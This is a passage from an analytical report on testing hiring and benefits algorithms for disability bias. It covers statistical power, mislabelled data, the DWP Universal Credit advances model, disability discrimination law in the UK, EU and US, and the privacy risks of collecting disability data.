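The numerator is 0.784 + 0.292 = 1.076. Dividing it by 0.06 gives 17.9, which squared is roughly 320 people. If the group makes up 0.5% of applicants, the company needs 320 ÷ 0.005 = 64,000 applicants. Detecting a fall to 16%, four-fifths of the normal rate, would take about 750 people from the group, or nearly 150,000 applicants.

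Few employers receive that many applications for comparable jobs. A provider that sells one tool to hundreds of employers might, so sample size is a weaker excuse for a large provider than for its customers. But the provider still needs to know which applicants belong to the group.

Testing more groups also raises the chance of a false alarm. At a 5% threshold, each test of a fairly treated group has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so 20 independent tests of such groups have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of producing at least one. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.25% here. But the company would then need about 630 people in each group to detect the same fall to 14%, almost twice as many as before.

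A company that tests many conditions must therefore accept either frequent false alarms or a greater risk of missing real harm. It can reduce the problem by choosing groups that it has reason to think the tool may harm. For example, there is already evidence that speech recognition works badly on stammered speech, so a low selection rate for people who stammer is much more worrying than the same rate for a group that nobody expected the tool to affect.

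### Missing and wrong labels

The calculations so far assume that the company knows who is disabled, but many applicants do not disclose an impairment. Those who do may have different experiences from those who don't.

Suppose 300 of the 1,000 disabled applicants disclose an impairment and receive extra time, and the tool selects 20% of them. The other 700 disclose nothing and get no extra time, and the tool selects 12% of them. The company records these 700 as non-disabled, along with 9,000 applicants who actually are non-disabled, and the tool selects 20% of those 9,000.

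| | Applicants | Selected | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded as disabled | 300 | 60 | 20.0% |
| Recorded as non-disabled | 9,700 | 1,884 | 19.4% |
| Actually disabled | 1,000 | 144 | 14.4% |
| Actually non-disabled | 9,000 | 1,800 | 20.0% |

The recorded data give a ratio of 1.03, so the tool seems to favour disabled people slightly. The true ratio is 0.72, below the four-fifths threshold. Collecting more data in the same way would make the company more confident in the wrong ratio.

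Wrong labels can also hide a difference. Suppose the tool selects 10% of applicants who stammer and 20% of everyone else, but 30% of the people labelled as stammering are hesitant speakers who don't stammer. The measured rate for the labelled group is (0.7 × 10%) + (0.3 × 20%) = 13%, which makes the disadvantage look smaller than it is. Sridhar found many errors of this kind in his and Wu's sample.

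Outcome labels may be the hardest to repair. Suppose the company counts people as suitable if they got a good performance review in a similar job. Of 100 workers who stammer, 60 could do the job well with reasonable accommodation, such as handling customers by email rather than by phone. Their employers offered none, so only 30 got good reviews. If the tool selects 24 of those 30 and nobody else in the group, its measured true-positive rate is 24/30, or 80%. If the rate for fluent speakers is also 80%, the tool passes the bias test. But it selected only 24 of the 60 people who could do the job with accommodation, or 40%.

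This error would remain even with a perfectly representative sample and complete disclosure. To find it, the company would have to ask whether the workers had the accommodation they needed when their managers assessed them.

### A real test of a benefits model

In the UK, people who claim Universal Credit, a benefit for those on a low income or out of work, can ask for an advance while they wait for their first payment. Since 2021, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a machine learning model to flag requests that may be fraudulent. Staff then decide whether to approve each flagged request. DWP has tested the model for bias several times, and the results show how much a test can depend on the way an organisation records disability.

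An internal DWP analysis from February 2024 found statistically significant disparities in referrals and outcomes for every characteristic examined, including disability. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the analysis under freedom of information law. According to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*, redactions hid whether the model was more or less likely to wrongly single out disabled people. DWP concluded that there were no immediate concerns about discrimination.

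In July 2025 DWP published a fuller analysis, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), which covered requests from April 2024 to March 2025. This time it did not test for disability. Claimants can answer optional equality questions, but DWP analyses a characteristic only if at least 70% of people have given an answer other than "prefer not to say". Too few of the claimants whose requests the model had flagged had done so. The only legally protected characteristic DWP could test was age, which it could work out from dates of birth.

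DWP compared claimants who had reported an illness with those who had not, using answers to a question in the benefit claim about "any disabilities, illnesses, or ongoing conditions". It warned that some of these conditions would not meet the legal definition of disability, and that nobody should use the results to approximate any protected characteristic.

The analysis used a referral ratio, which compares how often the model flagged each group's requests, and a correct-referral ratio, which compares how often staff refused the flagged requests. DWP treated a ratio below 0.80 or above 1.25 as "notable". This extends the four-fifths rule to work in both directions, since 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25.

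| Group | Compared with | Referral ratio | Correct-referral ratio | Did DWP consider the results consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 | Yes |
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | Yes |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | No |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | No |

The model was therefore much less likely to flag people who had reported an illness. DWP called this a "good" outcome because both ratios were below 1, which it took as a sign that the model was identifying risk effectively.

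The model flagged people who reported an illness only 37% as often as others, which is reassuring. Its accuracy is less reassuring, because staff were only 55% as likely to refuse a flagged request from someone in this group as one from another claimant. Overall, people who reported an illness were about a fifth as likely as others to have a request both flagged and refused (0.37 × 0.55 = 0.20). The refusal ratio for flagged people aged 55 to 65 was slightly better, at 0.58, yet DWP saw that result as a problem because the model also flagged them more often.

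DWP's consistency rule depends only on whether the two ratios point in the same direction. A model could therefore pass even if its flags were almost always wrong for one group, as long as it flagged that group a little less often than others. A low correct-referral ratio does not prove unfairness, because groups can differ in how many of their requests are borderline or obviously fraudulent. But it is a reason to look at the flagged requests from ill claimants. DWP planned to retrain the model to address only disparities in age and nationality.

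The outcome label may also be unreliable, because DWP counts a flag as correct if staff refuse the advance. Someone whose impairment makes it hard to find documents or answer questions quickly might be refused despite making an honest request, and the flag would still count as correct. DWP sensibly mixes flagged requests with a random sample of others, and does not tell staff which referrals came from the model or how risky the model rated them. This should stop staff from deferring to the model, but their own decisions may still be wrong.

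The illness figures also cannot show how the model treats people with a particular impairment, because they combine everyone who answered yes, from a blind claimant to someone with a short illness. Splitting them by impairment would leave very few cases. DWP told Parliament's Public Accounts Committee that staff had refused about 7,000 flagged requests in three years, or roughly 2,300 a year. A condition found in 0.5% of those cases would appear about 12 times a year. If it appeared only a fifth as often, in line with the illness figures, it would appear two or three times a year.

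Still, a small group can produce a clear result if the disparity is large enough. Claimants aged 66 or over made up only 0.1% of the data, but the model was 49 times as likely to flag them as it was to flag people aged 35 to 44, a statistically significant difference. DWP advised caution because the sample was small and because people of that age can claim Universal Credit only in unusual circumstances.

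### How DWP and its critics responded

DWP decided to keep using the model. It argued that a human always makes the final decision, that the model was about three times as good at finding fraud as random selection, and that a flag typically delayed a legitimate payment by only one day. It saw "minimal concerns" of discrimination but promised to retrain the model and repeat the analysis.

A median delay of one day gives little information about the people with the longest delays. The National Audit Office, which examines government spending, also noted in *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* that older claimants and non-UK nationals, whom the model referred too often, were more likely to have to find and provide extra evidence. Similar demands could be especially difficult for some disabled people, even if the model flags them less often.

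Campaigners have drawn stronger conclusions than the figures support. Public Law Project says in *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* that the model discriminated against disabled people. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* treats reported illness as a proxy for disability. If that proxy is reasonable, the 2025 figures point to fewer referrals for disabled people; otherwise, they reveal little about disability. The 2024 analysis did find a disparity, but its direction is unknown, so it is not evidence that disabled people were worse off.

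Amnesty International made a better-supported criticism in evidence to the Public Accounts Committee, warning that DWP may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination" (Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*). DWP's statistical threshold was reasonable, since a low response rate can produce misleading results. But DWP then concluded that there was little concern about discrimination, even though it had no direct test for eight of the nine characteristics that UK equality law protects. The missing data limited what DWP could find and was not evidence that the model was fair.

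In April 2026, Trendall reported that an "effectiveness assessment" due that year would explain how DWP had retrained the model. DWP wrote to the Public Accounts Committee about the assessment on 10 July, and the committee published the *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) on 3 September.

The following month, the MP Ben Spencer asked DWP how many claims AI models had referred for investigation and what the referral and outcome rates were by protected characteristic. The reply, published in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), contained no rates. DWP said it does not use AI or machine learning to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". This wording does not cover a model that sends requests to staff for review. In November, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that DWP was testing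 another model, which would choose existing Universal Credit claims for review. If DWP still lacks usable equality data, it will have the same difficulty testing that model for disability bias.

### Can technical methods help?

Meding explains that developers can try to reduce unfairness by changing the training data, the training process or the model's outputs. Multicalibration and worst-group training are meant to protect groups that an ordinary test would miss. Other methods are meant to get more information from the few cases available.

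Multicalibration adjusts a model's scores so that they are accurate within many overlapping groups at once. The software searches for a combination of group and score band in which the average score differs from the average outcome by more than a chosen tolerance. It shifts the scores in that combination to close the gap, then repeats the search until no gap exceeds the tolerance. If the combination contains a share w of all cases and the gap is d, the shift reduces the model's average squared error by w × d². For 0.05% of cases and a gap of 20 percentage points, the reduction is only 0.0005 × 0.2² = 0.00002, so a developer who watched only the overall error would hardly notice the gap.

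The interview company could define the groups in multicalibration by long pauses or repeated sounds instead of diagnoses, which would suit the task-based approach to disability described earlier. But the method needs enough cases in each group. With five people in a combination and a true rate of 20%, chance typically moves the observed rate by 18 percentage points, so the software might adjust scores to close a gap that does not exist. The method also fits the scores to the recorded outcomes. If managers gave poor reviews to workers who lacked accommodation, multicalibration would make the tool predict those reviews more accurately.

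Worst-group training can work without group labels. In one version, the developer trains the model to reduce its average error on the share of cases where its error is highest, such as the worst 0.5%. The average error for any group that makes up at least 0.5% of the data then cannot be higher than the average for those worst cases. This gives some protection to groups the developer has never thought of.

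The worst cases also include mistakes in the data. If 2% of recordings have the wrong transcript, they could fill the worst 0.5% four times over, and the model would be trained on errors. The developer would probably need some labelled examples to check that the method had helped the intended people. Good results in training may also not carry over to new data, because the model may have memorised its rare examples.

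### Combining evidence from several employers

Small employers could partly overcome the sample-size problem by pooling evidence. An employer with 2,000 applicants, 0.5% of whom stammer, has only ten people in the group. It would take 32 such employers to reach the 320 needed to detect a fall from 20% to 14%.

Employers could not safely test for bias by adding up their totals. Suppose employer A selects 40% of its applicants and employer B selects 10%, and neither treats people who stammer differently. If people who stammer are more likely than other applicants to apply to B, the combined totals will show a lower selection rate for them.

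| | Applicants who stammer | Selected | Other applicants | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 10 | 4 | 990 | 396 |
| Employer B | 40 | 4 | 960 | 96 |
| Total | 50 | 8 (16%) | 1,950 | 492 (25.2%) |

The combined ratio is 0.63 only because most of the applicants who stammer applied to the more selective employer, but it could be mistaken for evidence of discrimination. The employers should compare rates within each workplace before combining the results. They also need to use the same version of the tool, because a fault in one version may not exist in another.

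Employers could share counts instead of personal records, which might make it easier to comply with Article 4a's restrictions on passing on sensitive data. But very small counts can still reveal something about a person. If an employer reports that it rejected its only applicant who stammered, colleagues may know who it was. Pooling also doesn't fix non-disclosure. If labels from 32 employers are misleading because some applicants didn't disclose a disability, combining them produces a larger misleading sample.

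Some statistical models combine a group's data with data from similar groups as well as from other employers. This can make estimates for small groups less erratic, but it may also hide that a tool treats one group very differently. Suppose the tool selects none of 50 people who stammer, and the model gives the usual 20% selection rate as much weight as data from another 100 people. The model will estimate the group's selection rate as (0 + 20) ÷ 150 = 13%, so total exclusion will look like a moderate disadvantage. Anyone using such a model should report the raw figures too.

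### Testing one person at a time

A counterfactual test changes one detail about a person and checks whether the output changes. Glazko and colleagues, for example, compared CVs that differed only in disability-related achievements. Such a test doesn't require a large group of disabled applicants or a record of who later did well. It can also reveal a problem that average selection rates would hide. If adding membership of a disability organisation to an otherwise identical CV repeatedly lowers its rank, the company has a reason to change the tool, even if nobody with that membership has ever applied.

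A counterfactual test is harder to design for an interview. The company could use software to add blocks and repeated sounds to fluent recordings, then compare the scores. It would have found a fault if the scores fell, but it would learn less if they didn't, because a real applicant might also swap difficult words for easier ones, give a shorter answer or run out of time.

CVs can raise the same difficulty. Suppose an applicant has a two-year gap in employment because of depression. If the company removes the word "depression" and leaves the gap, it tests only how the word affects the tool's output. If it removes the gap as well, it has to invent two years of work, and the result will depend on the job it chooses.

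## What does disability discrimination law demand that bias tests do not measure?

Counterfactual tests and group comparisons both flag differences in results. Disability law prohibits unfair differences, but it also requires organisations to treat some people differently. An employer may break the law by giving every applicant the same 90 seconds per answer, even if disabled applicants do as well on average as everyone else.

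### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as sex, race or disability. An employer discriminates directly if it sets its software to reject anyone who stammers. Binns and Kirkham, who analyse the UK's Equality Act 2010, note that good intentions are no defence and that employers can rarely justify direct discrimination.

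Indirect discrimination involves a rule that applies to everyone but puts one group at a disadvantage. Binns and Kirkham mention lenders whose models link correct capitalisation in a loan application to creditworthiness. Someone with dyslexia may miss capital letters for reasons unrelated to repaying a loan. A claimant has to belong to the disadvantaged group and suffer the disadvantage herself, but she does not have to explain why the rule causes it. This helps claimants when the rule is part of a model that even its developer cannot fully explain.

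The organisation can defend the rule by showing that it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. A radio station hiring a live presenter might be able to defend a strict time limit on interview answers, but an accountancy firm would find it much harder.

Bias tests suit indirect discrimination best, because both involve comparing groups. But even here a test can show only the disadvantage, and someone still has to decide whether the job justifies the rule that causes it.

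### When identical treatment is the wrong

Sex discrimination law protects men and women in largely the same way, so an employer breaks it by rejecting a man for his sex just as it would by rejecting a woman for hers. UK disability law, by contrast, always allows an organisation to treat disabled people more favourably than others, and sometimes requires it. In a 2004 case that Binns and Kirkham quote, the country's highest court at the time said that disability law "does not regard the differences between disabled people and others as irrelevant".

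The main duty to treat people differently is reasonable accommodation. Under Article 2 of the CRPD, denying it is a form of discrimination. In EU employment law, the duty comes from Article 5 of Directive 2000/78 on equal treatment at work. Buyl, Cociancig and colleagues (2022) say in *Tackling Algorithmic Disability Discrimination in the Hiring Process* that this duty covers the entire hiring process and that a breach counts as discrimination. An applicant who stammers can therefore be entitled to a longer time limit even before anyone has assessed whether she suits the job.

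The law can require more of an employer than the everyday meaning of "reasonable" suggests. Binns and Kirkham report that British courts and tribunals have required expensive and difficult changes, and that a change can be reasonable even if it has only some prospect of working. But the employer, not the disabled person, chooses how to remove the disadvantage. An applicant who asks for a human interviewer may get extra time instead, if that solves the problem. An employer can even comply by accident, such as by using a platform that has no time limit. Compliance depends on what happens to the individual disabled person, not on the employer's motives or average results.

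### Equal pass rates and an unlawful test

Suppose an employer sets an online test of 30 questions in 30 minutes, with a pass mark of 21. If 120 of 200 disabled applicants and 1,080 of 1,800 other applicants pass, the pass rate is 60% in both groups. The ratio of the two rates is then 1, the best possible result.

One of the 80 disabled applicants who failed is blind and uses a screen reader, software that reads the contents of a screen aloud. Listening to the questions and moving between the answers takes her 1 minute 45 seconds per question, so she reaches only 17 questions in 30 minutes and gets 15 right. She had asked for extra time, and the employer refused. At the same speed and accuracy, she would have finished in 52.5 minutes and scored about 26.

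If the job does not require someone to answer such questions at that speed, and extra time would have placed little burden on the employer, the refusal was probably unlawful. The equal pass rates do not help the employer. Most of the other disabled applicants may have had impairments that did not affect their performance on the test.

The applicant needed 22.5 more minutes, and a developer could not make up for the missing time by adjusting group averages. If the employer added three marks to every disabled applicant's score, she would have 18 and would still fail, while disabled applicants who needed no help would also gain three marks.

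Unequal pass rates do not prove a breach either. Suppose the following year 90 of 200 disabled applicants pass, or 45%, while the rate for others stays at 60%. The ratio is 0.75, below the four-fifths threshold. But the employer might have made every adjustment that applicants needed, and the test might measure a skill the job requires. Some disabled applicants could have done worse because their schools taught them badly. The employer would then have met its duty of accommodation and might have a good defence to a claim of indirect discrimination. The gap would still be a reason to investigate, since some applicants may have needed extra time and been afraid to ask for it.

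### Adjustments in advance

In the UK, bodies that provide services or carry out public functions must plan for disabled people they have not yet met. A benefits office cannot wait for a blind claimant to complain before considering whether blind people can use its online form. Binns and Kirkham contrast this anticipatory duty with the reactive duty on employers. An employer is liable for failing to make an adjustment only if it knew about the disability or should have known.

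Automated interviews could weaken the reactive duty. A human interviewer would hear an applicant stammer and might then have to offer her more time. If software scores the recording and nobody listens to it, the employer could argue that it could not have known about the stammer. A tribunal might reply that an employer should not escape the duty by removing the person who would have noticed. Still, the applicant would be safer if she disclosed her stammer in advance, and many people have good reasons not to disclose.

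The anticipatory duty also has a limit. A service provider does not have to change the fundamental character of its service, so a restaurant does not have to start delivering food to someone who cannot visit it. Binns and Kirkham infer that a company whose service consists of AI probably does not have to offer an alternative without AI. This limit does not cover an airline that only uses AI to help sell its tickets.

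### Claims that need no comparison

UK law also prohibits "discrimination arising from disability", which Binns and Kirkham describe as distinctive to the UK. An organisation discriminates in this way if it treats someone unfavourably because of something that results from their disability, unless it can justify the treatment. If an interview tool marks an applicant down for long pauses caused by her stammer, she does not have to show that the tool treated anyone else better. The pauses need not be the main reason for her rejection, as long as their influence was more than trivial. The organisation has a defence if it did not know about her disability and could not reasonably have known.

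| Claim in UK law | What the claimant has to show | Role of group averages | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct discrimination | Worse treatment because of disability | May raise suspicion, but cannot give the reason for one decision | Usually none |
| Indirect discrimination | A general rule disadvantages people with her disability, including her | Can help to prove the disadvantage | The rule is a proportionate means to a legitimate aim |
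| Failure to make reasonable adjustments | A rule, a physical feature or the lack of an aid puts her at a substantial disadvantage | Not needed | The organisation took all reasonable steps or, in employment, could not have known about the disability |
| Discrimination arising from disability | Unfavourable treatment because of something that results from her disability | Not needed | The treatment was proportionate, or the organisation could not have known about the disability |

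Binns and Kirkham conclude that fairness for disabled people needs a "fundamentally different" approach from the one researchers use for other characteristics. Most research on AI fairness concerns decisions, but equality law covers any practice that puts disabled people at a disadvantage. For instance, comparing a system's outputs would not reveal poor protection of disability data, which Binns and Kirkham argue could itself be indirectly discriminatory because disabled people have particular reason to worry about who sees that data.

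The argument is strongest for reasonable adjustments, a duty that exists in some form across the EU and in the United States. It is weaker as a general claim about discrimination arising from disability, because few legal systems have an equivalent to that category.

### Where EU law is narrower

Directive 2000/78 covers work, including recruitment and vocational training, but not schools, housing or most public benefits. If an algorithm disadvantages a disabled person in one of these areas, they have to rely on national law, which varies, or on broader human rights law. The UK's Equality Act covers education, services and public functions as well as work.

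A proposed equal treatment directive would extend EU protection beyond employment. Ministers have discussed it for more than 17 years, but it needs the unanimous support of the member states' governments in the Council. The European Disability Forum's *Good news on Equal Treatment Directive* names Germany, Italy and Czechia as the most recent opponents.

In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal. Nine member states asked it to reconsider, according to the Council of the European Union. The Commission later wrote to ministers that it would keep the proposal and had made the directive a priority for 2026. It confirmed the decision to keep the proposal in October 2025.

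That has not ended the deadlock. The Council of the EU's *Draft Minutes* (2026) record that at a meeting on 29 June 2026 ministers adopted the AI Omnibus and "took note" of an update on the equal treatment directive. The EU widened the permission to look for bias in AI systems that decide on benefits or school places, but it did not give disabled people a matching directive against discrimination in those areas.

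### Can an employer be forbidden to use what it needs to know?

Binns and Kirkham illustrate their argument with an employer that uses AI to score video interviews and rejects some applicants with speech impairments. The employer could have the software adjust those applicants' scores. Developers often avoid such adjustments for sex or race because they fear committing direct discrimination. The adjustment would be lawful for disability, and Binns and Kirkham expect it would sometimes be compulsory.

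However, the software would need to know which applicants have a speech impairment. Data protection law gives a developer several possible legal grounds for using disability data only to test or train a system. But if software uses someone's health data to make a significant decision about her without human involvement, the GDPR requires either her explicit consent or a substantial public interest set out in law.

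An employer can rarely rely on an applicant's consent. UK law lists equal opportunity as a substantial public interest, but when Binns and Kirkham wrote in 2021, this ground excluded measures or decisions about a particular person. The employer might therefore discriminate indirectly if the software ignored the speech impairment, but breach data protection law if the software took it into account.

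Binns and Kirkham are not sure that this is a bad result, because an employer that cannot make an automated system both fair and lawful should perhaps not use it. But they also think that some disabled people might welcome a carefully adjusted system and would lose out if employers did not use one.

The AI Act's new permission to process health data probably does not remove the conflict. Anyone relying on it must delete the data after correcting the bias, which suits a developer repairing a model much better than an employer that enters each applicant's impairment into the model for as long as the model is in use.

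In practice, the conflict arises only when software decides alone and uses disability as an input. A recruiter can read an applicant's request and arrange a longer interview without giving the model any health data. The GDPR also has a separate exception for data that employers need to meet their obligations under employment law. The employer could also remove the time limit for everyone, which would require no disability data.

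Data protection law can help. When the GDPR allows a fully automated decision, the applicant can usually contest it and ask for a human to intervene, without having to prove that the software put her at a disadvantage. Binns and Kirkham note that this can be much easier than suing for discrimination.

### Why software struggles to accommodate people

Buyl and colleagues draw on ethics, law and computer science, and share Binns and Kirkham's view that disability needs a distinctive approach. They also examine whether a hiring system could work out accommodations automatically.

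To do so, a developer would have to model which limitations may result from an applicant's disability, how much each one matters for the assessment, and what change would compensate for it. Extra time on a test is fairly easy to represent, but depression is much harder because its effects vary so much from person to person. Buyl and colleagues warn that a vague model would be of little use, while a rigid one would miss differences between people.

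The legal standard is also hard to program. Whether an accommodation is reasonable depends partly on how much an employer should spend and how relevant the limitation is to the job, and the law gives no formula for either. Buyl and colleagues suggest that software could instead recommend accommodations to a recruiter, who would decide. They advise against fully automated hiring, but acknowledge that human involvement costs money and that recruiters can be biased too.

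This division of work is sensible, but it depends on the recruiter knowing the law. Buyl and colleagues report that employers are often unaware of the legal options for accommodation. Guidance on AI has done little to inform them. Buyl and colleagues reviewed 82 sets of AI ethics guidelines and found that only 27% mentioned disabled people, and none acknowledged that disabled people could help develop the principles.

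### Screening out one person

In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) has a rule specifically for tests and other selection criteria. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces discrimination law against private employers, explained in *The Americans with Disabilities Act and the Use of Software* (2022) how the rule applies to AI.

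An employer "screens out" an applicant if her disability lowers her performance on a selection criterion, or prevents her from meeting it, and she loses a job opportunity as a result. This is unlawful if she could do the essential parts of the job, with a reasonable accommodation if the law requires one. The EEOC gave the example of video software that judges problem-solving ability from speech patterns. The software is unlikely to score an applicant with a speech impediment fairly, and an employer that rejects her because of a low score may have screened her out.

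According to the guidance, vendors that call a tool "bias-free" have usually compared average results by race or sex and adjusted the tool to reduce any gap. Doing the same for disability would not prevent screening out, because one person may do badly on account of her disability "regardless of how well other individuals with disabilities fare".

Scientific evidence that a test works for most people does not establish that it complies with disability discrimination law. The EEOC gives the hypothetical example of a video game that measures memory well in the general population, but that a blind applicant with an excellent memory would fail because she could not see the screen. A tool may also predict how well people will work in typical conditions without accounting for the different conditions to which a disabled employee may be entitled.

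The Department of Justice's *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and Disability Discrimination in Hiring*, which covers state and local government employers, makes a similar point about pooling. An agency that designs its technology to be fair to blind applicants may still break the law if the technology discriminates against applicants with autism or epilepsy.

Employers also usually cannot blame the software vendor. According to the EEOC, if an applicant tells the vendor that a medical condition makes the test difficult, she has requested an accommodation, even if she never uses the term. If the vendor ignores her, the employer will probably be responsible, even if it never heard about the request.

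### Missing guidance and a narrow audit

The EEOC removed AI guidance issued under the previous administration from its website after a new acting chair took over in early 2025, according to *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Cooley. *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), a report by the law firm Seyfarth, confirms that the agency took down its 2022 document on disability. A page called "Artificial Intelligence and the ADA" remains online, but the National Law Review found that its link to the guidance was broken. The Department of Justice's guidance was still online in July 2026 and referred readers to the removed EEOC document for more detail.

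The ADA's rule on screening out remains in force, since the guidance that was removed was never binding. But applicants and small employers have lost a plain explanation of the rule, and the EEOC has lost some of its capacity to investigate. Seyfarth reports that the agency eliminated the jobs of many of its statisticians and labour economists, who help build cases of unintentional discrimination.

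The EEOC is also close to withdrawing decades-old guidelines that help employers avoid such discrimination, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The withdrawal could harm claims that rely on group statistics more than a claim by one applicant who can show how a test screened her out.

New York City requires employers to audit hiring algorithms, but only for race and gender bias, as Tech Policy Press' *When Algorithms Learn to Discriminate* explains. A tool could therefore pass the audit while rejecting everyone who stammers. Adding a single disability category would not fix this, for the reasons the EEOC gave.

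An employer might also struggle to get data for that category. Tech Policy Press criticises the EEOC's guidance for assuming that companies can audit for disability bias with data they may not collect. American law restricts what employers may ask applicants about their health. But the criticism applies to only part of the guidance, because an employer can tell applicants how a test works, invite requests for accommodation and respond to them without a database of impairments.

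### Two American disputes

The complaint by the deaf Intuit employee who sought promotion through a HireVue interview combines a group argument with an individual one. To prove that the platform performs worse for deaf speakers, her lawyers would need results from many people. Her request for human captioning raises the separate questions of whether she needed it to take part equally and whether Intuit could reasonably have provided it. Intuit denies the allegations. HireVue says no AI assessed her, but even if that is right, the questions about captioning remain.

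*Mobley v. Workday*, a case in a federal court in California, concerns software that many employers use to screen applications. Derek Mobley and three other applicants allege that Workday's tools discriminated against them and others like them. Mobley's own claims concern race, age and disability.

Another plaintiff, Jill Hughes, has asthma and survived cancer. The court dismissed her disability claim in March 2026 but allowed her to amend it. She now alleges that hiring tools can detect signs of illness, such as medical leave or "patterns consistent with treatment and recovery", and screen people out because of them. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that the judge, Rita Lin, allowed the amended claim to proceed on 22 June. HR Dive reports that Lin thought the new allegations strengthened the claim by connecting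 Hughes's rejections to this kind of screening.

The ruling only allows Hughes to try to prove that Workday's tools do any of this. If she succeeds, the case would show how a tool can discriminate even when its data has no disability field, because gaps and leave dates would act as proxies.

The same ruling matters for software companies more generally because Lin allowed claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act to proceed on the theory that Workday is directly liable for its own part in the screening, whether or not its customers are liable. Those claims concern age, race and sex, not disability. In July she refused to allow Workday an early appeal of a separate ruling on age discrimination, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

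### What individual complaints miss

Binns and Kirkham see weak enforcement as the main problem with disability discrimination law. A disabled person has to bring the case herself, legal help is scarce, and in a UK claim against a service provider she may have to pay the other side's costs if she loses. The courts have sometimes failed to make adjustments for disabled people who appear before them. The European Commission acknowledges that effective recourse for victims of discrimination across the EU "remains a considerable challenge" more than 25 years after the main directives.

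Suppose a tool used by 200 employers wrongly rejects 500 people who stammer in a year, and five of those people (1%) complain, each to a different employer. Each of the five employers can treat the rejection as an isolated mistake. An employer might settle by offering the applicant another interview and leave the tool unchanged.

Group statistics can reveal disparities that these complainants cannot see in their own cases. For example, Buyl and colleagues quote an estimate that disabled people are on average about 41% less likely than others to receive a positive response to a job application.

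*A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) defends American law on disparate impact, the counterpart of indirect discrimination, for a related reason. Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, argues that this law is one of the few ways to hold employers to account when automated tools reject qualified people for reasons nobody can adequately explain. The law leads to a practical question about any screening tool: "does it actually measure what the job requires?"

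Binns and Kirkham want more group evidence too. They complain that most practices are hard to challenge because there is little data on whether they disadvantage disabled people. They also recommend collective action under data protection law. A coalition of digital rights groups and trade unions used data protection and human rights law to defeat SyRI, a Dutch government system for detecting welfare fraud, so individual claimants did not have to challenge it alone.

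Statistics can also strengthen an individual case. Under Article 10 of Directive 2000/78, once a claimant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. An applicant who stammers might shift the burden of proof to the employer by presenting a test that shows the tool scores stammered answers badly. If the employer had also refused her request for a longer time limit, it would have to justify that refusal even if other disabled applicants had done well.

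## What are the risks of collecting more data about disabled people?

To show that the interview tool scores stammered answers badly, someone has to record people who stammer and store the results. They risk their privacy, mostly for the benefit of others. The risk is greatest for people with rare conditions, because they are easier to identify and the usual ways of protecting personal data work less well for them.

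### How a few facts identify someone

A condition that affects 1 in 10,000 people affects about five people in a town of 50,000. A company might remove the names from its records but keep each person's town, condition, sex and age band. With ten age bands, there are 20 combinations of sex and age. If the five people are spread randomly among them, each has an 81% chance of being the only one with their combination, since (19/20)⁴ = 0.81, and there is a 58% chance that all five are. Anyone who knows a woman in her thirties with the condition could probably find her record and read the rest of it, including her interview score.

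Stammering is much more common, so about 500 people in the town would stammer, or 25 for each combination of sex and age band. Knowing that someone stammers, along with their sex and age band, would therefore rarely identify them. But one more fact shared by 1 in 25 people, such as an unusual job or a second impairment, would typically reduce the 25 to one.

Most datasets cover only part of the population, which normally gives people some protection from being identified. If a dataset covers a tenth of a town and includes one woman in her thirties who stammers, she could be any of about 25 women. If she had a much rarer condition instead, she would probably be the only woman of that age in town who had it.

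The company could record people across a region of 5 million instead of just the town, which would raise the number with the rare condition from five to 500. This would make it harder to identify someone from written records, but a former colleague may still recognise a speaker's voice, especially an unusual one, even if a code replaces her name.

*The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by the digital rights network EDRi and eight other organisations, argues that such codes are not enough to protect detailed sensitive data. It says recent research shows that advanced AI tools can easily re-identify people. Article 4a requires strict security and limits on access as well as codes. Those measures help to keep outsiders away from the recordings, but they do not stop an authorised employee from recognising a voice.

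### What a trained model can reveal

Even after a company deletes a recording, a model trained on it can retain traces of it. Training adjusts the model to reduce its errors. For a fluent speaker, the model can learn most of what it needs from thousands of other similar recordings. If someone's speech is unlike anyone else's, the model may be able to reduce its error only by learning details of her recording.

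Researchers can measure this memorisation by training a model with and without a recording and comparing its accuracy on that recording. In an invented example, including the recording might raise accuracy from 94% to 95% for a fluent speaker, but from 40% to 90% for someone whose speech is very unusual.

An outsider who has a recording can check whether the model does suspiciously well on it. If it does, the recording was probably in the training data. This test, called membership inference, can reveal a diagnosis. A listener may be unable to tell early Parkinson's disease from tiredness, but if the model was trained only on people with Parkinson's, knowing that a recording was in the training data would reveal that the speaker has the disease.

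In a speech recognition study, Nguyen, Dinh and Phan found that the model did far better on some speakers' training sentences than on new sentences from the same people. An attacker might exploit this gap, but the researchers measured accuracy and did not attempt an attack, so their results do not show how often one would succeed.

Some attempts to make a model fairer could increase the privacy risk. Developers sometimes repeat rare recordings during training to improve accuracy, which gives the model more chances to memorise them. Article 4a requires a company to delete sensitive data once it has corrected the bias, but deleting a recording does not remove what the model has learned from it. Using recordings only to test for bias is safer in this respect because the model does not learn from them.

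### The cost of adding noise

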